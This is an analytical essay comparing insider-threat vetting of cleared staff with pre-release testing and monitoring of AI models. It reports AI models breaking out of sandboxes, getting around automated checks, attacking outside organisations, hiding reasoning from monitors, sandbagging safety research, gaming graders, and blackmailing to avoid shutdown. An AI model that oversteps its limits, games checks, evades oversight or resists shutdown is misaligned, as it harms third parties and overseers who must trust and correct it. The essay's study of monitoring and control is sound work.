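Since 2025 several agencies have also turned to polygraphs to find people who leak to the press. The Department of Homeland Security began testing employees early that year. In March 2025 Joe Kasper, then chief of staff to the Secretary of Defense, announced a Pentagon leak inquiry that would include polygraphs. The Washington Post later reported that the White House had halted the tests after Patrick Weaver, a political adviser at the Pentagon, complained that he might have to take one.

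The halt did not last. In October 2025 the Post reported that the Pentagon planned to require random polygraphs and nondisclosure agreements for more than 5,000 people, and by August 2026 investigators were testing members of the Joint Staff.

Random tests of thousands of staff have all the problems of polygraph screening, so they are harder to defend than tests of the few dozen people who had access to a leaked document. They also give employees a reason to avoid journalists even when they have nothing classified to discuss.

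### Insider cases since Teixeira

Three later cases suggest what exposes insiders now. Abraham Lemma, a contract IT administrator at the State Department, was arrested in August 2023. Prosecutors accused him of copying intelligence reports about Ethiopia and passing secrets to an official there. The State Department said it found him through an internal review it began after Teixeira's leak.

This is the clearest case of a check working. The review covered what people had been doing on the department's systems, and Lemma had allegedly copied material from dozens of reports unrelated to his work. But the review was a special one, prompted by a disaster at another agency, and by then he had allegedly been copying reports for months.

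In October 2024, Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst since 2016, printed two Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, took them home and photographed them. They appeared on the messaging service Telegram within about a day, which alerted the government to the leak. The FBI arrested him in Cambodia the following month. He pleaded guilty and received a 37-month sentence.

Rahman had been taking classified documents home since the spring. The CIA polygraphs its staff and monitors its networks, so he worked under much stricter controls than Teixeira did. Those controls may have helped the FBI identify him quickly, but they did not prevent the leak.

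Nathan Laatsch's case is the most awkward for the reforms, because he worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, which helps catch people who misuse their access. According to the charges against him, he emailed a friendly foreign government in March 2025 and offered it secrets, writing that he did not agree with the values of the Trump administration. The FBI received a tip about the offer, presumably from the government he had written to, since few others could have known.

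An FBI agent then posed as an official of that government. Over several days Laatsch allegedly copied classified information onto a notepad at his desk, hid the pages in his socks and carried them out of the building. He left a thumb drive of typed-up notes in a park in northern Virginia, and the FBI arrested him in May.

Laatsch allegedly copied documents by hand, much as Teixeira did in September 2022. Copying by hand is slow, but it doesn't trigger alerts for printing or downloading. The network can still record which documents a person opened, so a reviewer could ask why. That question would be less likely to expose Laatsch if the documents were part of his job.

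As far as the public record shows, continuous vetting did not expose Teixeira, Rahman or Laatsch. It may have stopped other people earlier, but these three do not seem to have left the kind of record it searches. Laatsch's reported motive was a political disagreement, which he revealed in an email to a government that apparently reported him.

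## What AI testing before release and monitoring after it have caught, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, test each major model before release and publish the results in a document called a system card. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release the following month because of such tests. By then both companies had also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and some of the break-ins had become known only months after they happened.

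### What Anthropic tested before releasing Mythos 5.2

On November 9, 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Some of the pre-release tests measured what the model can do. Expert teams worked on difficult biology projects with its help, and graders marked their reports. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the next threshold for biological danger. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that nobody knows what score would have changed it.

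Other tests measured whether the model breaks rules when it has the chance. Anthropic put it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, with deliberately weakened barriers. Anthropic then ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping, so a well-behaved model should fail most of them. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, did so in 21%, and Mythos 5, released in June, in 39%.

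Anthropic also examines the model's internals with interpretability tools, which translate some of the activity inside a model into a form researchers can read. An investigator uses these tools to go through transcripts of the behavioural tests, looking for things the model processed but did not write down.

Three outside bodies tested the model before release: the UK government's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. METR tested an early version that was better at such research than the released one. Mowshowitz thinks METR had time for so few tests that its evidence was close to anecdotal.

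Anthropic does not seem to give much weight to the model's descriptions of itself. Help Net Security lists Anthropic's evidence for predicting the model's behaviour as monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, external testing and interpretability. A clinical psychiatrist held about 20 hours of sessions with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found a relatively healthy personality, according to *Overview*, a third-party summary of that model's system card. Such sessions may help researchers who study the welfare of AI models, but they are weak evidence of how a model will act, because training shapes how a model describes itself.

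Anthropic concluded that the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations was low.

### Models that developers held back

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its flagship model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

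This is the best public example of a pre-release test working as intended. The problem was in the model's behavior, which is harder to test than its capabilities, and OpenAI presumably lost money by waiting. But the company had just paused training of its most capable models after a series of incidents and was under heavy public scrutiny, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would otherwise have made the same decision.

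Developers have also held models back for being too capable. In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking capabilities, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The tests led OpenAI to add extra safeguards but did not prevent Astra's release, which began on September 3.

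A positive result on a capability test is fairly solid evidence, since a model that has broken into a well-defended system has shown that it can. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently elsewhere.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. They also found evidence that models act covertly less often when they recognise a test, so a good result could partly reflect that recognition.

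Later figures are higher, but they measure different things. *Section 4a*, another part of the third-party summary, reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted only transcripts in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The share was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

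These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The main objection cheema raises is that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The 43% is hard to use without such an estimate, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or worse because it treats the consequences as unreal.

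Researchers can measure the effect by suppressing the model's internal representation of being in a test and running the test again. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, the model's deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning but released the model in April 2026.

Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, 36% and 35%, but Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.1 left it in 21%. This gives some reassurance, because something other than awareness, probably better training, must account for much of that gap. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic measured awareness in its audit transcripts and escapes in a separate set of scenarios.

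Some newer models show more awareness of being tested, which makes testing harder. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic had already reported a significant rise in how often Sonnet 5, a less capable model, voiced such awareness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

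### Conduct that came to light later

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which models exceeded their instructions during internal use, training or testing. The table gives the dates for four of them.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model breaks its restrictions | By about June 2026 | During monitored internal use | July 20 |
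| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's technical report followed on August 26 |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By July 30 | July 30 |
| OpenAI agents access a Medicare portal | June | August | By September 25 |

**OpenAI's long-running model.** OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work on hard problems for very long periods without supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model then behaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. In one case, staff told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the published instructions for the task said to post them on a public website. The model followed the published instructions, and spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox restrictions to do so. Earlier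 models had given up at that step, so a test that stopped when a model first met a barrier would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already used the result in their own work. In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When an automated check blocked it, the model found a way around the check and said openly that it was doing so.

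OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that can pause the work. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions because each step can look acceptable on its own. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This result is encouraging, but the test was not very hard, since OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to failures of the same kind. A replayed model may also not attempt the same misconduct again. In one of the missed cases that OpenAI rated low severity, a model had,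 without good reason, explored other machines and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees.

**The attack on Hugging Face.** On July 20, the day it published this account, OpenAI also concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks.) Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier, before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

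The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR reported this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. According to Fortune (2026), the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

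OpenAI had some warning, because its long-running model had already shown that a persistent model might look for a way out of a sandbox. But nothing published suggests that earlier tests had shown hundreds of agents cooperating to attack an outside company.

The incident led OpenAI to pause much of its model development for two weeks, Seetharaman reported for a news agency in September. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 under new safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller ones. OpenAI also changed its tests. The contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of unintended communication between agents, obeying warnings, and deceiving users. OpenAI now also runs alignment tests that can block a model before anyone uses it internally. This closes a gap, because testing only before public release does nothing to prevent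 harm during development.

Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests of hacking ability dating back to April. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

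In this case pre-release testing had found the general tendency. Anthropic reported in its June system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The model's internals indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Anthropic still rated its behaviour as better than that of most earlier Claude models. The card gave fair warning about the model's conduct, but it could not reveal that Anthropic had set up its own tests wrongly.

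Evaluation awareness could also make such an accident worse, because a model that mistakes a real company's network for part of an exercise has less reason to hold back.

Anthropic halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. By raising the estimate, Anthropic admitted that the earlier tests had justified less confidence than it had placed in them.

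In June, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI did not learn of this until August. By September 25 it had disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and it paused training of its latest models hours after the disclosure, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

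The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), gives a different reason for the pause. On September 20 an agent in a training run had got past restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI had stopped the run. OpenAI may well have paused training for both reasons.

OpenAI was finding similar conduct in its long-running model at around the time of the Medicare access, so the tendency was not new. It is more troubling that OpenAI took about two months to learn of the access. Staff were, by contrast, watching the long-running model closely and could pause it as soon as they saw a problem. Monitoring protects an outside organisation only if somebody checks the right records soon enough to act.

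### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers use monitors, often AI models themselves, to flag signs of misconduct in this text and in the models' actions. This works well when the reasoning describes the misconduct openly, as it did when OpenAI's long-running model wrote about evading the automated check, but badly when the reasoning leaves it out.

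GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed. The researchers found no sign that it hid coded messages in ordinary text, which suggests it may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

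These results show what Astra can do when instructed. OpenAI stresses that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol did. The improvement is probably real, because a lot of misconduct is visible in a model's actions regardless of what it writes. But if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, a model that wrote down less of its incriminating reasoning would also draw fewer flags.

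The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before release with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Part of the increase may be because Astra is a better hacker and would complete more of the attacks it began. Even so, the result makes it hard to accept OpenAI's claim of better alignment without qualification.

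Mowshowitz reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend, evading monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. In November, two months after Astra's release, Mowshowitz (2026) also reported in *AI #194* that it underperforms on safety research tasks. Developers increasingly want to use models for this work, and a model that holds back on it could be hard to distinguish from one that is bad at it.

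In response, OpenAI now checks all of Astra's tool use for signs of misconduct when outside customers use the model, as it already did inside the company. It does so even though the checks take significant computing power. It also says that researchers need ways to audit a model that do not depend on its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for each stage from research to public release and arrangements for disclosing incidents.

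### Outside testers after release

Independent tests of released models can at least compare companies on the same terms. The startup Gray Swan measured how often models scored well by exploiting gaps in a test without completing the task. Rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The test used only 25 scenarios, but differences that large are unlikely to be noise. A low rate in these scenarios does not rule out misconduct over longer tasks.

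Outsiders rarely see how a model behaves during training or inside the company, where the incidents of 2026 took place. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for them to work as embedded assessors, with access to some of the internal resources its own researchers use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

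Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* proposes that the US government treat AI models as potential insider risks. Apollo will also have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke this, and whether models have attempted it during internal use. They will also assess whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

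Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something that it cannot establish independently, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused.

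## How far the clearance cases apply to AI models

Several security researchers want agencies to manage AI models much as they manage cleared staff. The most detailed proposal is Apollo Research's June 2026 memorandum on insider risk, which Matteo Pistillo wrote with three co-authors. They start from a US government definition under which an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so it covers careless models as well as disloyal ones.

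The Pentagon already runs AI models on classified networks, and GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, has more than 1.3 million users. In laboratory tests, models have leaked information, sabotaged work and lied to the people overseeing them. Apollo Research concedes that models that do this in tests won't necessarily do it in real use. Most insider threat rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so agencies may not apply them to models.

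Apollo Research recommends that agencies test each model adversarially in the circumstances where they will use it, then monitor it continuously. It also recommends that they keep improving the controls that would limit the damage if a model got past both the tests and the monitoring. Agencies should decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, it says, and treat reliability as "a continuously validated operational condition" rather than settle it once when they buy or field the model.

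*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defence think tank RUSI, divides security measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures, such as vetting, come before someone receives access, and in-trust measures, such as monitoring, come afterwards. Both depend on foundations, such as governance and risk management. A pre-release evaluation of an AI model is a pre-trust measure. The FBI had no office to receive Mark Wauck's report about Hanssen's cash, which was a failure of foundations that better vetting would not have fixed.

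In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) proposes that intelligence agencies appoint counterintelligence officers for their AI models. The officers would track which data each model used and which reports it helped to write. They would also reassess a model when its developer changed its training, laboratories discovered new kinds of failure, or the agency gave it different work.

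Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, worries less about stolen secrets than about distorted analysis. A model that summarises reports can mislead analysts by leaving things out. If the model later proves unreliable, the agency will have to work out which conclusions to reopen, much as it would after arresting a spy.

### Is the risk really the same?

Apollo Research calls the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is true of the damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whether an analyst or a model leaked it. But the claim is less bold than it sounds, because almost any capable system with access to secrets is an insider risk if the definition includes accidents.

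The same precautions also may not work for both people and AI models. A credit check, for example, is useless on a model. Adversarial testing is hard to do on people. After the FBI sent a fake Russian to Brian Kelley's door, it could hardly have sent another the next week without making him suspicious. But a developer can present a model with the same temptation thousands of times, and the model need not remember earlier attempts.

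Google DeepMind's plan for controlling its own agents also borrows heavily from insider-threat practice. But Rohin Shah, who leads its safety and alignment team, told Fortune that "AI is systematically different from humans" (Kahn 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents*). One difference he meant is that agents may act much faster, and on a larger scale, than any rogue employee could.

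Apollo Research is less convincing when it says that the US government has "successfully" dealt with insider threats from its staff. The Teixeira, Rahman and Laatsch cases make that hard to accept, and RUSI's commentators think many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them. Checking again after granting access is still a good idea, but agencies should not assume that a measure works on models just because they have long used it on people.

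### The five failures, applied to models

Each of the five ways a check on a cleared person can fail has at least a rough counterpart in AI testing, though some matches are much closer than others.

The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph, and AI developers have skipped checks too. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI apparently did not require a model to pass an alignment test before OpenAI staff could use it. Smaller companies may do less. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) cites a 2025 index of 30 commercial AI agents, 25 of which had no published account of their safety. Some of those companies may have tested their agents privately, but their customers cannot tell whether they did.

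Ames passed polygraphs while he was spying, and a model can likewise look innocent in a test. Graves describes a case where Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and Anthropic's interpretability tools showed signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection. A reviewer who read only the model's output might have missed this. The case is probably the closest AI parallel to a spy's lie, although Anthropic had a kind of evidence that polygraph examiners lack.

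The CIA's acceptance of Ames's story about his wife's money is harder to match with an AI case. Anthropic's release of Opus 4.7 despite a moderately concerning result on deception is an imperfect match. The model was among those that broke into outside organisations, but nobody has linked the break-ins to that result. Anthropic also published its reasoning, so outsiders could disagree with it.

The comparison is weakest for warnings that never reach the people who decide. Teixeira's supervisors knew what he had done and played it down, and no published AI case shows a developer's staff doing the same for a model. But developers have held records that nobody read. *AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only through a retrospective review. That lapse is closer to the FBI's failure to check the logs of Hanssen's searches for his own name.

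AI agents may sometimes report one another. Google DeepMind set 100 of its Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One found a way to fool the grading system, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Eventually 14% of the agents cheated, but about a quarter reported the cheating, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). Such reports could help if someone is required to read them.

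Finally, a sound judgment can go out of date. Aaron Alexis used a five-year-old Navy clearance to get a different job. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* describes an agent that took unauthorised steps after it came across routine content that no attacker had planted. A test without such content would probably have missed the problem.

### The same model in a different job

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they stay the same until the developer trains it again. A model therefore cannot run up debts or grow resentful over a reprimand between assessments, as an employee can. If an agency always used the same weights for the same tasks with the same tools, one good assessment could stay valid much longer than a clearance does.

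Users bring new tasks, and operators add tools, let the model remember earlier sessions and rewrite its standing instructions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. The rates often changed more during one model's deployment than when OpenAI introduced a new model. OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during those periods, which may explain much of the variation. That is a reason to repeat a test when the instructions change, even if the model is the same.

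New versions make an old assessment even less useful. Anthropic's Mythos models left their sandbox far less often in November than in June, so a customer still relying on the June result would have greatly overestimated how often the current model did so.

Permissions raise a similar problem. John Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, told Kahn that access rules based on a person's role fit agents badly, because one agent may do the work of several roles. He wants permissions that change with each task, so an agent might open a database for one job and lose access minutes later. This resembles the need-to-know rule that the Army's network failed to enforce in Manning's case.

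### Records and copies

A background investigator can check an applicant's story with independent sources such as banks, courts and former spouses. A model does nothing outside the systems that people run it on, and most of what anyone knows about its past comes from the company that wants to sell it. This lack of independent sources makes outside testers more valuable.

But an operator can record everything a model does at work, which no agency could do with Hanssen. Graves points out that researchers can also study a model's training data, examine its internal activity, pause it and copy it. She thinks an agency that ignores these options will find that choice hard to defend later.

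The records are useful only if the model cannot tamper with them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and no agent in those cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. That is reassuring, but an agent that erased its traces well would probably not be in the catalogue, just as uncaught spies are missing from PERSEREC's database.

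A developer's mistake also affects every copy of the model, while an adjudicator's mistake lets in one bad employee. The copies share whatever weakness the developer overlooked, although the DeepMind experiment showed that they don't all behave alike. A developer should therefore examine a model much more thoroughly than an agency examines any one applicant. But the developer has a better remedy, because it can withdraw or retrain a model that thousands of people are using, whereas an agency that discovers one spy still has to look for the others separately.

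### Zeal without disloyalty

Graves observes that models do not betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego. Shah and Flynn (2026) report in *Securing the future of AI agents* that Google DeepMind reviewed a million tasks by its coding agents, and that most of the events it flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness to achieve a user's goal.

Overeagerness can still do serious harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer rejected a coding agent's contribution to a software project because an AI had written it. The agent looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from public reports, includes one in which an agent lost access to Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting. The study found no explicit case of a model trying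 to protect its goals from being changed.

The clearance cases offer little guidance here, because none of the five insiders did harm by trying too hard to complete an assigned task. Adjudicators look for divided loyalties and money troubles, but a tester should be more interested in what a model does when a rule stops it from finishing its work. Anthropic's sandbox scenarios measure roughly this. Training may also help. Gemini agents reached the systems of three real organisations during tests, and a Google executive said the model stopped each time, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*.

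Some of the models' misbehavior involved deception as well as clumsiness. In 25 of METR's 44 incidents, the agent combined overreach with some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. An agent may lie to get a job done even if it has no wish to hurt its employer. DeepMind's figures cover only what its monitors flagged, and a model that meant harm would have reason to avoid being flagged.

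Models can also behave as if they had a motive of their own. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers, and most showed some tendency to blackmail. The researchers had designed the scenario to create that pressure. Graves notes that Anthropic later reported a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This shows that training can remove a known problem, but it is little evidence of how a model would respond to temptations nobody has thought to test.

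### What 10,000 clean test runs can establish

The strongest argument for pre-release evaluation is that developers can repeat it on a scale that is impossible with people. Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times and sees no failures. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

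$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

If the true failure rate were higher than 3 in 10,000, the developer would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But even that rate would produce about 300 failures in a million uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 300. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of runs.

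| Test runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3 million | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

Whether 300 failures matter depends on what they are. An intelligence agency could not tolerate 300 leaked lists of sources the way a company could tolerate 300 badly formatted files.

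Developers typically test with hundreds or thousands of queries, while their models answer billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. To learn more from a small test, they estimate the probability that each query would produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They then track how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows, and extend the trend. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a good result for such a small test, but a factor of ten is a wide margin if a single failure would be a disaster.

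Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a related point about how much evidence a clean result provides. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100 prompts or one in 200. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to about 44%.

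Kaur prefers designing a better test to running more prompts, which is an inefficient way to study rare failures. If a test provoked failure in 90% of attempts on a dangerous model and only 10% on a safe one, a single pass would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the rarer rates. Such a test is hard to design without a dangerous model to try it on.

All these calculations assume the runs are independent. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 10,000 passes may show little more than how it behaves when tested, and repeated polygraphs have the same weakness.

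The tests must also resemble real use. Williams and colleagues tried to achieve this by having a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. Their forecasts of how often it would misbehave were generally within two to five times the rate that OpenAI later measured. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. An error of that size would turn the 300 failures above into more than 6,000.

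The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between their test environment and the live system, which they may be able to fix. But they found the error only because they repeated the measurement after release. An agency that tested only once would have kept believing the lower figure.

Developers also worry about kinds of failure they have never seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop looking for them. After each run, the method updates an upper bound on the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure. The developer stops when the bound falls below a limit chosen in advance. Unlike with a simpler statistical test, checking after every run does not weaken the guarantee.

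Background investigators have no comparable way to estimate how many kinds of trouble their interviews would still miss. The method requires test tasks that match real use or differ from it in known ways. It also requires someone to recognise a failure when it occurs, and testers might miss a well-hidden deception. The bound covers only new kinds of failure, so a known kind that the developer has not fixed can still recur.

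### Who has to act on an alert

Continuous validation also fails if nobody acts on the warnings, as happened with Teixeira and, for months, with Aragoncillo. OpenAI took a week to detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Business Today. An agency that monitors a model constantly could still fail as the FBI did if it leaves the logs unread.

This objection is sound, but it mostly supports deciding who must respond. Apollo Research calls for clear procedures for containing a model, withdrawing its access and reviewing what happened. Someone needs the authority to carry them out, preferably someone outside the team that depends on the model's work. Adkins kept quiet about Manning partly because he valued her as an analyst, and a team with a deadline would have a similar reason to excuse a productive model.

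Google DeepMind plans to have AI models supervise other AI models, which would greatly reduce how much people have to read. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects that a monitor might protect the model it supervises, in which case "the entire oversight architecture breaks", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). An operator can test for this by planting known misconduct and counting how much of it the monitor reports.

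False alarms are a more routine problem. In an invented example, agents carry out a million tasks, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would receive about 10,000 false alarms along with 90 real ones. Checking every alert would take about 840 hours at five minutes each, and staff would soon start to skim because 99 in 100 alerts would be harmless.

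However, a false alarm about a model does much less damage than one about a person. The CIA suspended Kelley for well over a year, while an operator can pause an agent, check what it was doing and let it continue a few minutes later. Operators can therefore be more suspicious of agents than agencies can be of their staff, especially before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending files outside the organisation. They could review a sample of less serious actions afterwards. Users will still complain about the delays, and an operator under commercial pressure may respond by making the monitor less sensitive.
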